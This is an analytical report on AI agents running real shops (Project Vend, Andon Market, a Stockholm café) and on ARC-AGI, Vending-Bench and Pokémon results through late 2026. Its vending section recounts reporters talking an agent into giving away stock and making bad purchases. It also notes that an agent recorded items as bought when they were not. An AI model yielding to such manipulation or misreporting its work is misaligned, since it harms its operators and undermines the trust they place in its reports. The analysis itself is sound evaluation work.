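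Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Sonnet 4 was evidently not enough to make an agent a competent shopkeeper. Most of the improvement seems to have come later, from Sonnet 4.5, the new procedures, or both.

By June 2026, Andon's Lukas Petersson was much more confident. He doubted that humans could do much better than the office machine (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He may be right, but his company builds these agents, and he gave no result for a person running the same machine.

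### Customers who want the shop to fail

After its own staff lost interest in tricking Claudius, Anthropic lent a machine to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tested the setups from both phases. Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days and ordered a live fish, according to the Journal's account as quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*. The machine lost hundreds of dollars.

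Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, a weaker source that summarizes the coverage, adds that Claudius started with $1,000 and at first refused inappropriate requests. It became less careful once about 70 journalists could message it. Investigative reporter Katherine Long needed 140 messages to talk it into an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All".

Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 after someone persuaded it that this would be good marketing. According to Briefly, Claudius could eventually spend up to $80 per order without approval. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so a person probably approved the purchase. If so, requiring human approval did not prevent a bad purchase.

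A shop can do well with ordinary customers and still fail with hostile ones, because a hostile customer can keep trying. Suppose an agent resists 99% of attempts to trick it. Over 140 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 76%. Long's messages were not independent, since she could build on earlier answers, which probably made her task easier. In a shared chat, everyone else can then copy the trick that worked. A single bad answer in a newsroom can therefore determine the shop's profit, which in a friendly office depends on the agent's average behaviour.

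A later test at Fortune suggests that agents may have become harder to fool. Before a conference, about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters asked an Andon agent called Vendo to buy supplies. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel paper that named senior staff. The results aren't directly comparable with Claudius's, because Vendo had a different job and fewer people tried to trick it.

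Vendo struggled to handle many requests at once. It lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. The night before the conference, it ordered everything in a rush, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson told Fortune that the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. A larger shop has more parallel tasks, even when every customer is honest.

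### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened a gift shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. The manager is Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon gave it $100,000, a bank card and a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. Luna found contractors, chose the stock, set the prices and interviewed job applicants. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on New York Times reporting, reports that the rent is $7,500 a month and that the two shop assistants earn $22 to $24 an hour.

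Luna kept ordering candles, in many sizes and scents. It ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale in the shop. The shop had no price tags, so customers had to pick up a phone and ask Luna what things cost. Mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days.

Early sales were low. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, which also draws on the New York Times, puts revenue at $2,000. The shop had been open for about one or two weeks, so it was taking in roughly $130 to $290 a day. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the business had lost about $13,000 and, by Luna's estimate, needed about $500 a day to break even.

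If Luna meant $500 in sales, the estimate looks too low. Rent is $250 a day and one assistant costs $176 to $192 for eight hours, which leaves about $70 for stock. If stock costs half the retail price, the shop would need to sell about $860 of goods a day, at least three times its early revenue, to cover rent and one assistant. The office machines had no comparable costs, and their customers told the agent what they wanted to buy.

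Accounts of the shop's profitability conflict. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported no profit on 21 April. The next day, Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, quoted Backlund as saying that Luna "is making a profit". Bloomberg reported the $13,000 loss on 23 April, but a week after Backlund's remark appeared, Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) called the shop "reportedly profitable". Backlund may have meant that Luna was selling goods for more than they cost, which is possible while the business as a whole loses money.

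In April, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted the shop would be profitable within three months, but that the founders thought this unlikely. In August, Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that the shop had made sales but still no profit.

Stan's main subject was an assistant who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. It then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon reviewed and carried out. When playing Pokémon, Claude also sometimes failed to use the right information in its notes.

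Backlund thinks Luna can do each part of the job but may lack a strategic element. The shop's random stock supports this view. Its losses alone do not, because many new shops lose money in their first months and nobody knows how a human manager would have done with the same lease and budget.

### Mona's café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm a week later, with an agent called Mona as manager. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained food permits and advertised for staff, while human baristas made the coffee. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reports that the café, which then ran on Google's Gemini, had taken in more than $5,700 since opening. It had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, but much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs.

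Mona's ordering was as odd as Luna's. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling.

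By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Even at $10 each, these would bring in less than $100 a day. The $5,700 in sales by May averaged more than $130 a day, so trade has probably fallen since the opening weeks.

Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese article, attributes the café's trouble to a decision Mona made in the summer. Some pastries weren't selling, so Mona stopped ordering fresh food and kept only a wrapped chocolate ball that doesn't spoil. Customers who came in for lunch left. The article also says that Andon had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, which, if true, did not rescue the café. But it puts the opening in June instead of April, so its details call for some caution.

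Tuutti also found that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café's revenue. In the vending simulation, even GPT-6 Astra costs only about $2.20 per simulated day. The models and prices differ, but a real café seems to need far more work from its model than a simulated vending machine does, because staff send messages, deliveries go wrong and customers telephone the manager. Model fees could therefore determine whether a small real business makes money.

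### A fair before-and-after test

None of these businesses shows how much a newer model improves a real shop. Project Vend comes closest, but almost everything about it changed between its first and second phases.

| | Project Vend | A fair test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | The only planned difference |
| Tools and instructions | Anthropic kept revising them | The same for both models |
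| Customers | Staff grew tired of asking for discounts | A similar mix, with the same planned attempts to cheat |
| Human help | Staff stepped in when the agents got into trouble | The same rules for both models, with every hour recorded |
| Locations | One office, then offices in three cities | Matched machines |
| Profit | Included costs not stated | After all costs, including model fees and labour |

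Anthropic could run the old and new models at the same time on machines in offices in different buildings, then swap them halfway through so that a busy office wouldn't make one model look better. If the machines shared a building, customers would go to whichever agent gave bigger discounts. A third machine running the old model with the new tools would show how much the tools help without a newer model. The Journal's reporters tried an old and a new setup in one newsroom, but the model and the tools changed together, and what the reporters learned from one setup could help them defeat the other.

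Each condition would also need several runs. This is affordable with office fridges but not with shops like Andon Market, where rent and one assistant cost nearly $13,000 a month. Running two models in five such shops each for six months would cost more than $750,000 before buying any stock. Petersson's claim about human performance would be much cheaper to check. Andon Labs could give a person the same fridge, budget and customers for a few months, and count the person's wages as a cost, like the model's fees.

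## Scores on the ARC-AGI puzzle tests

The ARC-AGI grid puzzles allow a much fairer comparison of models than real shops, which differ in too many ways. The ARC Prize Foundation gives every model the same puzzles, hides the ones it uses for scoring, and runs most of the tests itself. But companies know the format well and can train models on any number of similar puzzles, which weakens the comparison.

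A solver has only a few examples to work from. In the puzzle below, invented for illustration, 0 is an empty cell and every other number stands for a colour.

```
            Input      Output

Pair 1      2 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
            0 0 5 0    0 0 2 0
            0 5 5 0    0 2 2 0
            0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0

Pair 2      3 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
            0 5 5 5    0 3 3 3
            0 0 0 5    0 0 0 3
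            0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0

New grid    4 0 0 0    ?
            0 0 0 5
            0 5 5 5
            0 0 0 0
```

The 5s become 2s in the first pair and 3s in the second, so the rule can't be that every 5 becomes a 2. A rule that fits both pairs is that the shape takes the colour of the cell in the top left corner, and that cell becomes empty. In the new grid, the 5s therefore become 4s and the corner becomes empty. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, ten colours and less obvious rules.

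Models usually receive the grids as rows of numbers, as they appear here. A person looking at a coloured picture sees the shape at once, but in the text a cell and the one below it can be 30 numbers apart. A model's scores on these puzzles can therefore improve a lot without any improvement in its ability to interpret images.

### ARC-AGI-1

François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. The first formal competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles. The winning program used program search, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one turned every example input into the right output. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that most approaches stayed below 20% until 2024.

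The next big gain in the competitions came in 2024 from test-time training, in which a system adjusts the numbers inside its model to fit a puzzle's examples before it answers. A system using this method scored 53.5% on the private puzzles. In December the o3 preview scored 88% at an estimated $20,000 a puzzle, though the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* says only that it cost over $1,000.

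In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% at its lowest reasoning setting for $0.67 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The price of the same score had fallen by a factor of at least 1,500, and perhaps 30,000, in about a year and a half. Some of that drop may reflect practice on similar puzzles as well as cheaper reasoning.

Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in June 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of model scores on all three versions of the test. That is slightly higher than the scores of the two people used as the human reference. By late November, ten entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had scored exactly 98.5%. They may all be missing the same answer, possibly because something is wrong with a puzzle, but this is a guess. Either way, ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish between the best models.

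### ARC-AGI-2

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grid format but required longer reasoning, such as applying several rules in order or working out what a symbol means within the puzzle. A typical puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

At the launch, The Decoder reported an average human score of 60%. A panel of people could solve every puzzle, at about $17 per puzzle. The 60% is lower than either average in the later paper by Chollet and colleagues, so the choice of human average matters here too. It makes little difference for o3, which scored 4% at the launch, 3.0% in the paper and 6.5% in a list that ARC Prize published in June 2025.

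| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | June 2025 | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4 | June 2025 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 17.6% | $1.17 |
| NVARC, competition winner | 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31.1% | — |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | November 2025 | 45.1% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (high effort) | May 2026 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
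| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 92.5% | — |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 95.0% | — |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 95.8% | — |

The November 2025 figures come from the forum post, NVARC's score from *ARC Prize 2025*, and the rest from the foundation's announcements and score lists. NVARC competed under tight computing limits, so its 24% isn't directly comparable with the scores of commercial models.

The table leaves out two results from February 2026, 72.9% and 84.6%. The best systems therefore passed the 60% human average that winter, well before Opus 4.8 came out. No system has matched the panel's 100%. Opus 4.8 cost less than a sixth as much as the panel, although most of a volunteer's fee is for attending.

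### Where the gains on static puzzles came from

The first large gain came when models began reasoning before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models that don't do this still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Later large gains came with new models, while more reasoning by the same model helped only up to a point. In June 2025, o3-pro cost nine times as much per puzzle as o3 and scored lower. Raising Opus 4.8's effort from low to medium added more than nine percentage points to its ARC-AGI-2 score, but raising it from medium to high added less than half a point.

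Program search also returned in a new form, in which a language model writes a program meant to solve the examples, ordinary software runs it, and the model uses the errors to write a better one. ARC Prize (2025) calls this cycle a refinement loop and expected such loops to improve AI reasoning further in 2026. SOAR, which won second place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, also trains the model on records of its own searches. It raised the scores of open-source systems to as much as 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

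These loops work because the software can instantly check a program against the examples, and a program that fails to reproduce any of them is wrong. Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco gift shop, had no such check when it ordered candles, and it could take weeks to find out that the candles weren't selling. Progress from these loops may therefore not carry over to the shops.

The third possible source is practice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could get around secret test puzzles without seeing them. It would ask a model to invent and solve puzzles of the same kind, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of repetitions, the invented puzzles would cover so many of the possibilities that little in the secret set would be new. The foundation believes something like this has happened with both static versions,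 by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used the colour code unprompted, which shows that the model knew the format but doesn't show how much it had practised.

NVARC did this openly, training a fairly small model on artificial puzzles and then using test-time training on each new one. Two other winners of the 2025 paper awards solved some of the puzzles with specialist models that lack broad knowledge. The Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than a large language model. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, where o3 scored 6.5%. CompressARC trains only on the puzzle it is attempting, and it solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1.

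Early scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles were weak evidence of general ability, since small systems that could do nothing else could match them. That objection doesn't apply to scores above 90%, which only large models have reached, but the companies haven't disclosed enough about training to show whether those scores come from practice on such puzzles or from better reasoning. Testing the models on puzzles of a new design is a better way to find out.

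### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March, replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which object they control or how to win. The official prompt contains only a statement that the model is playing a game, an instruction to win, and directions for replying.

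The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as flowers, so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. They also had programs make up to a million random moves to check that a player could not get past the first level by luck. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

There are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 games each. The foundation tests commercial models on one hidden set, which is semi-private, and keeps the other, which is fully private, for a competition. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practice on the public games would help less.

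The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline, using the squared formula described at the start of the report. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that restarting a level also counts as an action. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%.

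Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who gave up don't affect it. Anyone who takes more actions than the baseline loses credit quickly because of the squaring. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring method should also put the average well below 100%.

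One cost-saving rule may also have lowered the early scores. The foundation stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as a human on a level. It considers the effect negligible because such a level would earn at most 4%. But the model also loses any credit it would have earned on later levels if it had eventually learned the game.

According to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, the best score at release was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. Several models released since then reached human-level averages on the static puzzles but still did badly on the games. GPT-5.6, for instance, scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

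### Forgetting between moves

After GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, ARC Prize looked for the reasons. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the two models' recorded reasoning with it. This method can show where a model went wrong, but it can't easily show whether the model or the harness caused the mistake.

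OpenAI read the same kind of logs for GPT-5.6 Sol and at first also thought the model was not very bright. Then OpenAI noticed that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 frames fit, and fewer if there are spaces between the numbers or if a move sets off an animation. In a long game, the history would no longer include the model's first experiments.

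OpenAI reran the public games with two of its standard settings on. The first keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the second compacts old messages instead of dropping them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

Chollet accepted this kind of change. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but allowing general settings that any customer can use. He thought companies could use different settings if they reported both the settings and the cost.

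That article's headline repeats a claim that the scores don't support. Sol's 38.3% is from the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% is from the harder semi-private games. With the original harness, Sol's semi-private score was about three fifths of its public score. If the same ratio held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same minimal setup for every company and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

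| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and history compacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% (13.3% on public games) | 38.3% on public games, in OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The columns show that both the model and the harness greatly affect the score. Press coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that this comparison mixes the two effects, though TNW's first reports had made it too. With the Standard harness, the two models still differ by 55 percentage points. With the richer settings, Sol scored only 38.3% even on the easier games, so those settings don't enable every good model to finish the test.

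The Standard column is not fully consistent either. ARC Prize updated its prompt in May after noticing that GPT and Gemini models responded to the old one differently from other models. The Decoder also says the foundation may have tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, Opus 5's lead over Sol in July was smaller than it looked, but the comparison between Sol and Astra would not be affected.

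### What the second harness adds

The adapter contains no information about the games, unlike the harness that gave Claude Opus 4.6 a strategy for one of them or the Pokémon harnesses that supplied maps. Each model has to discover the rules itself, but the adapter lets it build on what it has already worked out. The 99.9% is therefore a fair measure of what a customer could get from Astra on similar tasks, while the 62.7% is better for comparing companies and tracking progress since March.

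With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the gain probably came from how the adapter handles the history. But both features are switched on together in the published comparisons, so nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributes.

With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at "low" effort, half its score with no reasoning. There is no obvious reason for this, and the result suggests that small differences between single scores mean little. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort levels.

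More reasoning also lowered the cost of the tests. The Standard run cost $49,791 with no reasoning and $26,098 at maximum effort, presumably because a model that has worked out how a game works needs fewer moves to finish it. The best adapter run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received roughly $13 per game, plus $5 if they finished it. Astra no longer needed more actions than people did, but it still cost about 19 times as much per game as a tester who finished.

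ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people, since even a model that could finish a game might have to explore far more. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra instead beat the human baseline on 96% of the levels and took 51.7% fewer actions on average. The foundation now describes the pattern as close to all or nothing, because once a model understands how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as people do.

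Astra's notes partly show how it does this. It invented a compact notation for each game, with coordinates for the controls and an ordered list of planned changes. When the foundation let it run code in a separate test, it wrote programs that simulated the game and searched for a solution. In a maze with guards, it began with a route-finder, added programs for combat and then for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. This is the same refinement loop as in the static puzzles, except that the model has to build its own check by predicting what the next move will do.

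Several research groups have designed agents around that idea. *Schema* (2026) tests one that tries to work out a game's rules and write them as a program. These groups can usually test only on the 25 public games, because the foundation doesn't release the others for general academic use. The foundation warns that public scores are not a valid measure of progress, and to show this it published a program that scores 100% on all 25 games by replaying human moves. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia, but doesn't say which games the model played.

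### Results since Astra

Other models soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. In November it added Claude Fable 5.2 with 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon with 99.09% and GPT-6.2 with 100.00%. ARC Prize doesn't say which harness was used for these scores. Its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which matches the adapter result, so the later scores aren't a fair comparison with Astra's 62.7%.

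Less capable models are still far behind on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 81.7% and 83.9% respectively on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling scores 2.55% and Sonnet 72.44%. If the two models used different harnesses, that could explain much of the gap, since the adapter raised Astra's low-effort score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Even so, Inkling's results show that a model can do well on the static puzzles and badly on the games, at least in some harnesses.

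Leaks of the test games are a growing concern. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to the company's servers, and it acknowledges a small risk that they will leak. Between July and late November, it listed 19 entries with scores on these games. The fully private set would be a better check, but the competition that uses it limits entrants to one graphics processor for nine hours without internet access, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). The largest commercial models can't run under those conditions.

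Astra's score fell by 37 points when it lost its earlier reasoning, which is some evidence that it had not simply memorised the games. A model that remembered a solution could recall it on every move, so the loss should hardly matter. But Astra could still have trained on many similar games, which would teach it how their designers think without giving away the answers to these ones. Its advantage over human testers might then partly reflect experience, since most of the testers were seeing this kind of game for the first time.

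### Reading numbers and seeing pictures

The games also reach the models as text. A higher score means that a model has become better at finding objects and movement in rows of numbers, but it does not measure how well the model interprets images.

Papers disagree about whether finding the objects is the hard part. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in March that neither perception nor the format held models back, because Opus 4.6 could play one game very well when a harness gave it the right strategy. One game is weak evidence, and a strategy may also tell a model what to look for. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception affects results on these games more than planning does. OpenAI's experiment suggests that memory matters too. All three explanations could be right for different models, since a model that can't pick out the objects gains little from remembering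 its mistakes.

The direct test of a model's vision would be to give it the same games as pictures and as text. Image tests such as ZeroBench and vision-only Pokémon runs measure a related skill. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but when Hu gave it only screenshots of Pokémon Crystal, it never got across the first road. Although that was one session, and the game requires much more than vision, it is a good reason not to treat the grid scores as evidence that models can now interpret images.

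### The argument over general intelligence

ARC Prize once called ARC-AGI the "only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence". It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* defined beating the test as matching human efficiency on games the system has never seen, averaged over the private games. By that standard, Astra with the adapter has probably beaten the test, at least on the semi-private half.

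At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on the model as the point when AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize praised Astra as a step change but declined to call it AGI. It noted that the games are small, have fixed rules and always have a definite goal, unlike most things people do. It also said it had warned when the test launched that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

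The foundation has responded to each solved test by building a harder one, which can look like moving the goalposts. It is open about this, and describes the remaining gap between people and machines as a moving target by definition. Its position on harnesses is more awkward. In March it wrote that the official leaderboard would use none, because a future AGI would not need outside help designed for the task, but six months later it was publishing two harness results side by side. This is defensible under Chollet's distinction, because the adapter uses general features that OpenAI had not built for the games. *ARC-AGI-3* had also predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in the companies' products.

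Live Science was less careful in its criticism of the 99.9% score. It described the adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use and attributed the score to heavy prompt optimisation. But ARC Prize documents both harnesses in its open-source repository, and TNW notes that the adapter uses features available to any developer working with OpenAI's models.

Critics also pointed out that OpenAI's draft for journalists gave a score of 98.6%, while the published post gave 99.9%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, used the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. The first figure matches Astra's adapter score at maximum effort, and the second matches its score at high effort. OpenAI seems to have switched to the better of the two settings, which raised the reported score by 1.3 points and hardly changes the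 result. The critics had a stronger case on other tests, where OpenAI changed several published figures after the launch.

A better reason for doubt is that Astra improved much less elsewhere. It scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis calculates from many tests, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse than Sol on a set of workplace tasks and on tests of customer support and scientific programming. If a large rise in general ability had caused the jump from 7.8% to 62.7%, those results should have improved more clearly too. The games seem to have measured something narrower than general intelligence, though Astra did make progress on other things, including long documents in OpenAI's own tests.

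ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI systems can improve themselves. These will be harder to score against people because they have no final level and no agreed number of moves.

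## How the rates of closure compare

Badges, dollars and puzzle scores have no common unit. One way to compare progress on them is to divide the improvement that models have made by the improvement they needed to make:

share of the gap closed = (latest best score − first best score) ÷ (human reference level − first best score)

The first best score is the highest score any model got around the time the test came out. A result of 100% means the best model has reached the human level, and a higher result means the model has passed that level.

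When ARC-AGI-2 launched in March 2025, o3 scored 4% and the average human tester scored 60%, a gap of 56 percentage points. By February 2026 the best model score was 84.6%, a gain of 80.6 points, or 144% of that gap. The best models thus passed the average tester within eleven months. The human panel as a whole scored 100%, and the same gain closed 84% of the gap to that score.

| Test and human reference level | First best score | Later best score | Share closed | Time taken |
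|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, average tester (60%) | 4% | 84.6% | 144% | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-2, whole panel (100%) | 4% | 95.8% | 96% | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, human baseline (100%) | 0.50% | 62.7% | 62.5% | Just over 5 months |
| Vending-Bench 2, estimate of a good strategy ($63,000) | $5,478 | $16,484 | 19% | About 12 months |
| Pokémon Red | — | — | No meaningful figure | — |

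The ARC-AGI-3 row stops in September 2026 because that is the latest record known to come from the Standard harness. GPT-6.2's 100% in November would close the whole gap, but it probably depends on the Provider Adapter harness.

Progress on the puzzles was also much less steady than these totals suggest. On ARC-AGI-2, models had closed 8% of the gap to the average tester after three months, 73% after eight and all of it after eleven. On ARC-AGI-3, they had closed 1% after two months and 30% after four. Anyone extrapolating from the first two or three months would have expected both gaps to last for years.

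### Dollars or doublings

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon set the newest vending record with a balance of $16,484, $970 more than GPT-6 Astra's, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model went on general release on 10 November (Franzen, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, 2026), about a year after Gemini 3 Pro set the first record of $5,478.

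When Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July, the best balance had doubled in eight months, but the gap to $63,000 had closed by only 10%. With Carbon's result, the best balance is triple the first record and the gap has closed by 19%. The two measures differ so much because $63,000 is more than eleven times the first record.

A logarithmic scale measures progress in doublings instead of dollars. Getting from $5,478 to $63,000 takes about 3.5 doublings, and by November the models had completed 1.6 of them, or 45% of the distance.

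The choice of scale matters even more for predictions. At the $822 a month that Andon Labs calculates, the best model would take nearly five more years to get from $16,484 to $63,000. If balances kept tripling every year, it would take about 15 months. The slower estimate seems safer because a machine with a limited number of customers can't double its profits indefinitely, but a year of results is a short basis for a five-year projection.

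Dividing a model's improvement by its initial gap to the human score works as a measure of closure only if the model starts below the human level. In the original shop-keeping simulation, the only human tested finished with $844, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, so the gap to be closed was −$1,374. If a later model had averaged $3,000, the formula would give −57%, even though the score had improved.

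Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* shows how much it helps to have both a human score and a theoretical maximum. Agents look at about 20 photographs of an apartment and draw its floor plan. Random answers score 0 and perfect ones score 1. Gemini 4 Carbon and the human reference both score 0.586, so Carbon has closed all of the gap between random answers and the human, but only 59% of the gap to a perfect plan. The $63,000 for the shop is more like the perfect plan than the human score. If Andon Labs measured an experienced shopkeeper on the same simulation, the 19% could turn out to be far too low.

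### Why Pokémon gives no percentage

Finishing a game, which means beating the champion, is a pass-or-fail measure. Counting badges gives more steps but misleading results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's three badges as the starting score, the share of the gap closed stayed at 0% for most of 2025, although later models were getting faster. By February 2026, Opus 4.5's eight badges had raised that share to 100%, but no Claude model finished the game for another three months.

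Step counts don't solve the problem. Only a model that finishes the game has a total step count. The total published for Opus 4.7 is doubtful, and each of its steps could include more button presses than a step by earlier models. Counting steps to a fixed point, such as the exit of Mt. Moon, is a little better. But improvement at one obstacle is weak evidence of improvement at the next, as Opus 4.5's long search of the Cinnabar Mansion showed.

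Hours of play are easier to compare with human performance. Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, roughly twice the 26 hours people log for Pokémon Red. The formula can't be used here because it needs a first score, and no earlier Claude had finished FireRed.

Planned Obsolescence proposes comparing how much computation a person and a model need to reach the same result. It puts a ten-year-old's brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a leading model at perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. On those figures, 26 hours of a child's play takes as much computation as about 234 million tokens, and a model that finished the game with fewer would be the more efficient learner. Planned Obsolescence suggests Claude already is. This is hard to confirm, because the estimate for the brain is very rough and Anthropic did not publish how much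 computation the run used. Still, the comparison shows that a model can take longer than a child to finish the game while using less computation.

### Record-holders and every release

The formula uses only the best score, so it ignores every model that did worse than an earlier one. In September 2026, five new models from three companies had results on Vending-Bench 2. Astra's balance closed 17% of the gap to $63,000. Claude Fable 5.1 finished $56 below the first record, so it closed none. The five models' average balance was $11,027, which closed 10% of the gap. That average is slightly harsh because it compares typical models with a starting point that was a record, but it is closer to what a customer who picked a new model at random would have got.

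The difference is largest for Anthropic, whose later models have not clearly beaten Opus 4.7. The latest, Fable 5.2, finished with $9,628. Anthropic's record has risen slightly since April, but a customer who always switched to its newest model would now earn $1,309 less than in April.

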